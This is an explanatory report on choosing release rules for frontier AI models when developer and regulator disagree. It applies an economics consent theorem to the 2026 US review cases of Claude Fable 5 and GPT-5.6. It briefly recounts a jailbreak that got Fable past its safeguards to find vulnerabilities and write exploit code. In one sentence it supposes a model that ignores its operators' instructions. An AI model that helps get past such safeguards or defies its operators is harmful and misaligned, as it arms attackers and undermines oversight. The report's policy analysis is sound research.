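# Choosing a release rule for a frontier AI model when developer and regulator want different things

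## Background: who decides on a release, and the three kinds of rule

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. Before putting one on the market, a developer runs pre-release evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Some measure usefulness, and others test for dangerous capabilities. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, testers may give the model a set of computer systems and count how many it breaks into without help. The developer then uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

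In the United States, the developer no longer decides entirely alone whether to release a frontier model. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them, with no person directing each step, if it has suitable tools and access. Before the release, OpenAI strengthened its protections, and federal officials reviewed the model under an arrangement that both sides describe as voluntary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

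### The American review process

The review is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section has federal agencies build a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with them on choosing those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example.

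The cutoff in this scheme determines only which models qualify for review, not which ones the public gets. The order doesn't specify what result would lead the government to object, or what happens if it does.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains why cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Whether a model can exploit a given software flaw is a fairly objective question, so a regulator can set a cutoff. It is much harder to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The article also describes how the order was narrowed before it was signed. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had floated vetting models the way the Food and Drug Administration vets drugs. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for a review that was still voluntary. The final version cut this to 30 days and added section 3(c), under which nothing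 in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models.

On paper, a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the possible gaps, along with criteria that cover too few models and a window too short to find the risks. Just Security argues more bluntly that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer.

Other critics think the scheme constrains developers too much. In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market, and OpenAI had then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In his view, these events put pressure on every developer planning a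 release to cooperate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the order an involuntary preapproval regime.

The White House rejects the description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said the order bars mandatory licensing, but its wording does not support that. Section 3(c) states only that the section itself creates no power to require licensing. It does not change the export-control laws, which the government used in June.

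The government can stop a release it objects to, and this matters more for the choice of a release rule than the legal label does. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the June order but had no choice except to comply. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence, since OpenAI called its own restraint voluntary. Still, a developer who has watched both cases has good reason to get the government's agreement first. In that sense, an American release now needs consent from both the developer and the government. This approximates practice rather than stating the law, and it doesn't hold for any model that officials never examine.

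As of early December 2026, the terms of that second consent had apparently still not been published. Fortune reported that leading AI companies met at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework that the order had called for. The administration had no plans to publish it, and Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the text was still not public, leaving outsiders unsure even which models it covered.

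Six AI companies signed a further accord with the president on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord, also voluntary, provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

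*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law under which developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check those claims. A law that required approval would instead make developers wait for the government's permission before releasing anything.

### Payoffs, beliefs and curvature

Release rules are easier to compare if we reduce the situation to one number and two functions. The number is the evaluation result, x, which runs from 0 to 1. If a model breaks into 40 of 100 test systems, x is 0.4. Real tests are noisy, but for now we treat x as exact.

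The developer's payoff u(x) is what the developer gains or loses if a model with result x is released. The regulator's payoff v(x) is the same for the regulator, meaning whichever public body can stop the release in practice. Both payoffs are zero if the model isn't released, so each side prefers release when its payoff is positive and no release when its payoff is negative.

In this example, the developer's payoff is u(x) = x² − 0.1 and the regulator's is v(x) = 1 − 2x². Both are invented and were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

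| Evaluation result x | Developer's payoff u(x) | Regulator's payoff v(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | −0.28 |

At 0.2 the model is too weak to earn back its launch cost, so the developer prefers not to release it. At 0.8 it is dangerous enough that the regulator prefers no release. Both gain from a release at 0.5.

Before the test, neither side knows x, but each has a prior belief about how likely each result is. Suppose both consider the three results in the table equally likely. The expected payoff of a policy is the average of the payoffs it would produce, each weighted by its probability. If the model is released whatever the test shows, the regulator's expected payoff is (0.92 + 0.50 − 0.28) / 3, or 0.38. The regulator in this example would therefore gain on average from always releasing the model, even though it would refuse a release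 if it saw x = 0.8. When x can take any value between 0 and 1 and the prior has density f, the expected payoff from always releasing is the integral ∫ v(x) f(x) dx.

How a payoff changes with the score matters as well as its level. A model certain to score 0.5 has the same average score as one equally likely to score 0.2 or 0.8. But the uncertainty lowers the regulator's payoff from 0.50 to an average of (0.92 − 0.28) / 2, or 0.32, and raises the developer's from 0.15 to an average of 0.24, so only the developer prefers the uncertain model.

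The regulator's payoff curve here is concave, meaning that it bends down. For any two results a and b, the payoff at their midpoint is at least the average of the two payoffs, or v((a + b)/2) ≥ (v(a) + v(b))/2. The developer's curve is convex, meaning that it bends up, and the inequality is reversed. Economists call a party with a concave payoff risk-averse and one with a convex payoff risk-seeking. A party whose payoff is a straight line is indifferent between a gamble and getting its average result for certain.

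A regulator's attitude to risk is separate from its strictness. Subtracting 0.3 from the regulator's payoff at every result lowers the highest score it would accept from about 0.71 to about 0.59. This makes the regulator stricter, but its payoff curve bends exactly as before, so its attitude to risk has not changed. A regulator could also be very hard to satisfy and still have a straight-line payoff.

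Preferences are aligned when the developer and the regulator rank the possible results in the same order, and opposed when any result that is better for one is worse for the other. A reliability test probably produces aligned preferences, since customers and officials both want a model that makes fewer mistakes. A dangerous-capability test is more likely to produce opposed preferences, because customers often want the same capability that worries the regulator. The invented payoffs above are opposed because u always rises with x and v always falls.

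The two sides can both favor a release even though their preferences are opposed. In the example, both gain from any release with a result between about 0.32 and 0.71, although within that range the developer always prefers a higher result and the regulator a lower one. A real government's payoff also may not always fall as the result rises. Executive Order 14409 also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A government with that aim sees some value in capability too.

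### Three rules on one line

A release rule, fixed before testing, determines whether each possible evaluation result leads to release. The results that lead to release form the release set. The diagram shows the three most important kinds of rule on a line from 0 to 1, where # marks release and a dash marks no release.

```
            0         0.5       1
Threshold   ############--------    release up to 0.6
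Interval    ------########------    release from 0.3 to 0.7
Tail        ####------------####    release up to 0.2 and from 0.8
```

A threshold rule has one cutoff and allows release on only one side of it, either above or below. "Release the model if it breaks into no more than 60 of the 100 test systems" is a threshold rule, and so is "release it if it answers at least 90 percent of medical questions correctly". Most people have this kind of rule in mind when they speak of a safety standard.

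An interval rule allows release only when a model's test result falls between two cutoffs. In the diagram, a model that breaks into fewer than 30 systems is withheld because it offers customers too little, and one that breaks into more than 70 is withheld because it is too dangerous.

The tail rule also has two cutoffs, but it releases models whose results fall outside them, either very low or very high. (The name is unrelated to "tail risk", the chance of an extreme loss.) For example, it might release a model that breaks into 10 systems or one that breaks into 90, but not one that breaks into 50. This can make sense as a bargain, even though it releases the most dangerous models and blocks milder ones. When the two sides have opposed preferences, the regulator likes the weakest models best and the developer likes the strongest, so the rule releases each side's favourites and blocks the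 models in between. Whether any regulator should accept such a bargain depends on the payoffs and on how much it learns about the result before it consents.

If each side saw the result before saying yes or no, the invented payoffs would lead to release only between 0.32 and 0.71. If the rule is fixed in advance, a side may agree to a release set that includes some results it dislikes, because the others make up for them on average, as with the regulator's 0.38 above. The two parties therefore have a real choice about the shape of the release set, since each can stop a release, they disagree about which results are good, and they have to settle the rule before anyone knows the result.

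The answer comes from an economics theorem that Yingkai Li and Boli Xu proved about projects that need the consent of two parties. Their paper is not about AI. This report applies the theorem by treating a frontier model as the project and its developer and regulator as the two parties. The application is only as good as the match between real payoffs and the ones the theorem assumes.

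## Writing down what each side gains at each evaluation result

Li and Xu's theorem starts from two payoff curves, u(x) and v(x). Anyone using it must draw these curves separately for each evaluation, because the same developer and regulator can have aligned interests on one test and opposed interests on another.

Suppose testers try 100 tricks for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, and x is the share that its safeguards stop. The regulator prefers a high x because fewer attackers get help. The developer usually does too, since a model that is easy to misuse can embarrass the developer and drive away customers. Both sides' gains then rise with x, so their preferences are aligned.

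On the test of how many systems a model breaks into, by contrast, a higher score probably makes the product both more valuable and more dangerous. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* lists the strongest of three new models at $5 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), the middle one at $2.50 and the cheapest at $1. Customers pay for much more than hacking skill, and stronger models may cost more to run, so these prices are only loose evidence that revenue rises with a cyber score. But the post also presents gains in cybersecurity and biology as reasons to want the model, and describes automated checks against misuse in the same two fields. On tests of those capabilities, the developer's curve rises with the score, while the regulator's falls, at least beyond some point.

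Two episodes from the summer of 2026 show how this conflict plays out.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

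The trouble started when Amazon researchers used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon shared its report with administration officials on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but failed. Late that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

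Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick cited in his letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the jailbreak had prompted the action and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

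Anthropic thought the government had misjudged the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new frontier releases. In later tests, the company found that GPT-5.5 and several other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

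It is unclear how much testing lay behind the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). But Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that the order followed a report of one jailbreak, with no systematic finding that Fable was riskier than other models.

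On 26 June the government let a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

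### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before launch.

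OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But it objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. It also thought the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working exploit by itself.

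The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July. Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but gave no details (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the changes persuaded officials or further testing alone was enough.

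### What the episodes reveal about the payoffs

Past decisions like these show whether a payoff was positive or negative at a few points, but very little about how large it was or how the curve bends. Both developers wanted an immediate wide release, so u was positive. In June the government preferred no wide release, so v was negative, but it accepted one in each case within three weeks.

That reversal is hard to explain if v depends on capability alone. Fable's underlying model was the same on 1 July as on 12 June, so its score on a test of raw cyber capability should have been about the same too. Yet the government's payoff seems to have gone from negative to positive. Perhaps the new classifier made the difference, or the government had hardened its systems, or officials had concluded that the jailbreak was less serious than they had thought. Each of these would raise the whole payoff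 curve and leave the model at the same x. A payoff curve drawn against a capability score therefore holds only for particular safeguards and a particular state of the country's defenses, and should be labeled with both.

The two sides also seem to have been measuring different things, so they could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about the release. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, which is an argument about the model's total capability. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added roughly nothing to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

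Politics may also have played a part. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, since it had not acted against GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. He bases that judgment on a comparison of the two models at coding, which is weak evidence about their capability for cyberattacks. The GPT-5.6 case is also evidence against a grudge being the only motive. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the government restrained OpenAI, which, as the Center for American Progress notes, had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. But the government only made a request of OpenAI, whereas its order to Anthropic had penalties attached. If the government's gains depend partly on who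 built the model, evaluation results won't capture that part.

### Curves that change direction

A government gains from capable models partly because defenders of computer systems look for the same flaws as attackers. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that normal defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government seems to recognize this benefit too. It let Mythos return before Fable, although Mythos had fewer safeguards, and the first recipients were organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovCon Wire.

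A government may also want capable models so that it can compete with other countries. Lutnick said the work on approving Fable was meant partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The administration also has a program for selling American AI systems to allies, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the June order conflicted with it.

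With benefits like these, v may rise at first and then fall. A weak model brings the public little benefit, a moderately capable one helps defenders more than attackers, and a very strong one does more harm than good. For example, suppose the public benefit of a release is 2x and the expected harm is 3x². Then v(x) = 2x − 3x², which rises until x reaches 1/3, falls after that, and turns negative above 2/3.

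The developer's curve can turn down too, because developers lose money and reputation in a disaster. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can, so the warning doesn't show how much this one affects a release decision. Anthropic also warns in the filing that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). u(x) includes the expected cost of a recall after launch, as happened with Fable, but not the cost of being refused permission, because no release counts as zero.

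To see the effect, take the developer's payoff from before, u(x) = x² − 0.1, and subtract an expected disaster loss of 3(x − 0.8) at results above 0.8. At x = 0.8 the payoff is still 0.54. At x = 1 it drops from 0.90 to 0.30. Combining this curve with the regulator's new one gives three ranges:

| Evaluation result x | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff | Preferences within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
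| 0 to 0.33 | rises | rises | aligned |
| 0.33 to 0.80 | rises | falls | opposed |
| 0.80 to 1 | falls | falls | aligned |

This is a mixed case. Both sides gain from a release when x is between about 0.32 and 0.67, and almost all of that interval lies in the opposed range. The other ranges may still matter because the release set can extend beyond that interval.

Even on the safeguard test, the developer's and regulator's preferences are less aligned than they first seemed. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch, and the classifier it added in June flags still more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The regulator may want every attack stopped, but the developer could decide that blocking 99 percent instead of 98 would annoy too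 many customers to be worthwhile. From that point on, their preferences are opposed.

### Several risks behind one score

A cyber score measures only part of what can go wrong. The Center for American Progress, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, divides AI risks into misuse by people, malfunctions such as loss of control over a system, and systemic risks such as mass job loss. For example, a model that breaks into few test systems could still ignore its operators' instructions.

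The same problem arises within cybersecurity. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. Suppose a test averages those two skills. A model that scores 0.8 at finding flaws and 0.2 at attacking would get 0.5, and so would a model with the scores reversed. The regulator would much rather see the first released, but v(0.5) would have to be a single average over both kinds of model, weighted by how likely each is.

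It is better to score the two skills separately. But the rules described so far use a single score, so a regulator with several needs a way to reduce them to one. It could set a simple pass mark for most of the risks and negotiate a release rule only for the score on which the two sides disagree most. This simplification works badly if a good result on one test could make up for a poor result on another.

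Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what a frontier model can do depends on context, prompting and the tools connected to it. The score of a model tested without tools may be a poor guide to what the same model can do with a web browser and a set of hacking tools.

### Capability, risk or compute

So far x has mostly been a capability score, but rules can also use other quantities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three of them in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

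A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter requirements on their providers. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it early. But it is a very imperfect guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Executive Order 14409 filters with a capability test instead, while Sexton would define the models that need vetting by both training volume and capability.

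A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, such as the number of test systems it breaks into. Capability is a better indicator of danger than compute is, and testers can measure it more reliably than they can measure risk.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation guidance, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds are the most direct way to express what a regulator cares about, but Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions. They recommended that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would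 push risk above it, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities.

The choice of quantity also affects how accurately anyone can draw the two curves. On a capability scale, the developer's payoff is fairly clear because customers pay for capability, but the regulator's also depends on the safeguards. On a risk scale, the developer's payoff is less clear, because a strong model with strong safeguards and a weak model with weak ones can carry the same estimated risk. The regulator may not mind which is released, but the developer earns far more from the strong one. On a compute scale, both curves are averages over models that may differ widely.

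Changing the scale can also change how a curve bends. In the original example, with u(x) = x² − 0.1 and v(x) = 1 − 2x², suppose that estimated risk is s = x². The payoffs in terms of s are s − 0.1 and 1 − 2s. The preferences are still opposed, and each side still breaks even on the same models. But both curves are now straight lines, so the same developer that looked risk-seeking on the capability scale looks indifferent to risk on the new one. Describing a side's attitude to risk therefore requires choosing a scale first.

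### A short procedure

For any evaluation, four steps are enough to get started:

1. Name the measured quantity, along with the safeguards, tools and prompting in the test. "Share of 100 test systems broken into, with the release safeguards switched on" is specific enough. "Cyber risk" is not.
2. Mark each side's break-even results, where its payoff crosses zero. For the developer, the lower one is the weakest model worth launching. Past decisions can help with the regulator's. In June 2026 the official who spoke to Axios put the bar at the level of Mythos. But this was the level at which a model had to go through the administration, so the government's break-even result may have been higher.
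3. Mark where each curve rises and where it falls. A rough sketch will do, since only the direction matters at this stage.
4. Classify the case. It is aligned if both curves rise throughout or both fall throughout, and opposed if one rises throughout while the other falls. If either curve changes direction, treat the case as mixed and write down where the relationship changes, as it does at 0.33 and 0.80 in the table above.

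## Reducing the rule to a set of results, and when one cutoff is enough

A release rule depends on the two payoff curves, but also on who designs the test, who sees the score and whether the other side can believe what it is told. Li and Xu's model specifies the last three. In it, one party designs a test and can propose a project, and the other accepts or refuses. For a frontier AI model, the developer is the first party and the regulator is the second.

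In the earlier safeguard test, x is the share of attempted tricks that the safeguards stop, and both sides want a high score. Suppose every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and a release gives the developer a payoff of u(x) = x − 0.3 and the regulator a payoff of v(x) = x − 0.7. These numbers are invented. The developer gains from releasing any model that scores above 0.3, but the regulator gains only if the score is above 0.7.

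### What each side does and sees

The model has four steps:

1. The developer publicly chooses a test, before anyone knows x. Choosing a test means choosing how much of x will come to light. One test might report the exact score, another a letter grade, and a third only pass or fail.
2. The developer runs the test and sees the grade in private. It doesn't learn x itself unless the test reports x.
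3. The developer drops the release or proposes it. If it proposes, it can claim any grade it likes, truthfully or not.
4. The regulator accepts or refuses. It knows how the test works and what the developer claims, but it hasn't seen the grade. If it is indifferent, it accepts.

The important assumption is that the developer can commit in advance to running a test but not to reporting the results honestly. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) makes the same assumption about the chair of a company board. The other members can see that the chair has investigated a business plan, but they cannot verify the chair's summary of the findings.

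Comparison with a model that guarantees honesty helps show why it matters so much. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must by law report the full outcome. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to a conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and, at random, three in seven of the innocent ones. It flags 60 percent of all defendants, and the judge convicts everyone flagged because half of them are guilty.

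The scheme fails without the duty to report honestly. Kamenica and Lin (2024) point out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the judge would then ignore the prosecutor and always acquit. This prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the evidence, so the judge can learn nothing from what he says.

The regulator has more reason to believe the developer in the safeguard example. That developer loses from releasing a model that scores below 0.3, so there are models it would rather not release, and the regulator knows this.

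AI developers have reported results selectively when the rules allowed it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, let a few preferred companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. In a simulation of a model family with a true average score of 1200, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on such a platform before one release.

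The companies hid real scores, whereas the developer in Li and Xu's model runs one public test and may lie about the grade. Economists have also studied hidden results, and their findings depend on the details. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) consider a sender who can run several secret tests and show only the most useful outcome, but can't fake one. Under fairly general conditions, this sender does as well as one who must report everything. The audience allows for the hidden attempts, so a good result has to be stronger evidence than if the sender had only one try.

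*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) reaches a less favorable conclusion for a sender who first commits to a public test and can then run extra tests in secret. This sender does worse than an honest one if the audience knows little about how many extra tests the sender can run and if some results of the public test would tempt the sender to reveal more. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) covers an intermediate case, in which the sender influences a study's report only with some probability, and finds that raising this probability can benefit the audience.

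Li and Xu's assumption fits best when a regulator relies only on the developer's own summary, and fits badly when officials run the tests themselves, as CAISI did with GPT-5.6.

### Why pass or fail is enough

Li and Xu's Theorem 1 shows that some test with only two outcomes, pass and fail, serves the developer at least as well as any more detailed test. The developer therefore gains nothing by using several passing grades in the hope that the top one would win over even a strict regulator.

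Suppose the safeguard test gives an A for scores from 0.7 to 1, a B from 0.4 to 0.7 and an F below that. If the developer reported honestly, the regulator would accept an A, which means an average score of 0.85, and refuse a B, which means an average of 0.55. But a developer that has just seen a B still expects to gain 0.25 from a release, so it claims an A. The regulator expects this and treats a claimed A as a score anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The average over that range is exactly 0.7, so the regulator still accepts, and A and B in effect become a single passing grade.

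The general proof is similar. If any two grades would both lead the developer to propose a release, the developer will always claim the one more likely to win the regulator's consent. If both are equally likely to win it, merging them changes nothing. The developer can also merge all the grades after which it would drop the release, which leaves one pass and one fail.

This argument works even if the regulator's standard is private and could take any of a thousand values. But a duty to report honestly can make the best test far more complicated. *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) studies a designer who has this duty and faces people with private information, who may have more than two possible actions. With one such person, the best test reveals some results exactly and groups others into intervals. Each interval can contain up to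 two more grades than the person has possible types.

A pass-or-fail report is also enough when several regulators must all agree, because the developer then has to convince only the strictest one. It may not be enough when only some of them need to agree. Suppose either of two agencies can clear a model, but one likes only high results and the other only low ones. A single passing grade that covered both high and low results could imply a middling average that neither agency accepts. Du and colleagues show that two passing grades can help, each persuading one agency. This works only if the developer makes the same public report to both agencies. If it could report to each privately, it would tell each one whatever that agency most wanted to hear, and the second grade would lose its value.

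### Turning the test into a release set

A pass or fail test only divides the possible scores into two groups, so Li and Xu's Theorem 2 reduces designing a test to choosing a release set, R. If the score is in R, the model passes, the developer proposes a release and the regulator accepts. The regulator learns only that the score is in R, an arrangement called pooled approval here.

With a known regulator and a prior density f, the developer's problem is:

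```
Choose R to maximize    ∫ u(x) f(x) dx  over R

subject to              ∫ v(x) f(x) dx  over R          ≥ 0
and                     ∫ u(x) f(x) dx  outside R       ≤ 0
```

The condition on v, the acceptance condition, requires the regulator not to lose on average over the whole release set. The condition on u outside R ensures that the developer doesn't expect to gain from a release after a fail. Otherwise, it would claim a pass, and the regulator would have no reason to believe any pass. When the developer doesn't know the regulator's standard, it maximizes the product of its payoff over R and the probability that the regulator accepts.

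A test could also pass models with a given score only some of the time, as the prosecutor's investigation does with innocent defendants. Theorem 2 shows that the developer never needs to do this when scores vary continuously. Instead of passing a random half of the models that score between 0.4 and 0.5, it can pass only those with particular scores in that range, chosen to give both sides the same expected payoffs. The prosecutor can't do this because a defendant is either guilty or innocent, so there is no range of values to choose from.

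The table below compares four release sets for the safeguard test, each containing every result at or above a cutoff. A failed model contributes zero to the expected payoffs.

| Cutoff | Average passing score | Average failing score | Developer's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none fail | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.245 | −0.035 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 |
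| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0.045 |

The developer prefers a cutoff of 0.3, its own break-even score. The regulator refuses it because the average passing score is only 0.65. Raising the cutoff to 0.4 brings that average to 0.7, which is just enough for the regulator to accept. The change lowers the developer's expected payoff only slightly, from 0.245 to 0.240. The regulator does no better than if it had banned every release, because its gains from models scoring above 0.7 exactly cancel its losses from those scoring between 0.4 and 0.7.

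A regulator that could see the score would require a score of at least 0.7. It can't get the same outcome by asking the developer to use 0.7 as the pass mark and trusting the developer's report. Models that failed would score 0.35 on average, which is above the developer's break-even point, so the developer would want to release them and would report a pass.

With a stricter regulator, there may be no believable test. Suppose the regulator gains only from scores above 0.85. A cutoff of 0.7 would make the average passing score high enough, but the developer would again lie after a fail. No other release set works either. The developer stays honest only if it expects at least as much from the rule as the 0.2 it expects from releasing everything, and no set that this regulator accepts gives it more than 0.165. The regulator therefore refuses every proposal, even though both sides would gain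 from releasing any model that scores above 0.85. A penalty for releasing failed models could make the developer's reports believable again.

Kamenica and Lin proved that with finitely many states and actions, and setting aside rare coincidences, a sender benefits from a binding promise of honesty exactly when its best test under such a promise involves randomness. That result doesn't carry over to this case, because the score is continuous. The developer's best test under a binding promise is a cutoff at 0.7, which involves no randomness, but the developer still can't use it without the promise.

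### The price of the regulator's consent

The table compares only cutoffs, but a release set can have any shape. For example, the developer might do better by passing scores from 0.35 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1. The developer can find the best set without trying them all by treating the regulator's expected payoff as a budget that must not end below zero. Including a score in R adds to the budget if the regulator likes that score and uses some of it up if the regulator dislikes it.

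Now let η (the Greek letter eta) be the price of the regulator's consent, meaning how much developer payoff one unit of regulator payoff is worth. η is never negative. Each evaluation result then gets a combined score:

**h(x) = u(x) + ηv(x)**

The best release set contains every x for which h(x) is at least 0. It always includes x if the developer and the regulator both gain from a release at x, and never includes x if both lose. If one gains and the other loses, whether x is included depends on the price.

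If the regulator would accept the developer's favorite set, η is zero and h equals u. Otherwise, η is the smallest value at which the regulator breaks even over the scores where h is at least 0. In the safeguard example, the regulator breaks even at a cutoff of 0.4, where u is 0.1 and v is −0.3. Since h must be zero at the cutoff, η is 1/3.

The developer in effect compares its gain from including each score with the regulator's loss. Including a score of 0.5 gives the developer a gain of 0.2 and the regulator a loss of 0.2, a ratio of 1. For a score of 0.35, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.35, a ratio of one-seventh. The minimum ratio for inclusion is one-third, so 0.5 is worth including and 0.35 isn't. This minimum also gives the effect of a little leniency. If the regulator tolerated an expected loss of 0.001, the developer's expected payoff would rise by about a third of that.

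To prove that no other acceptable set does better, let R\* be the set given by the formula and R′ be any other set that the regulator accepts.

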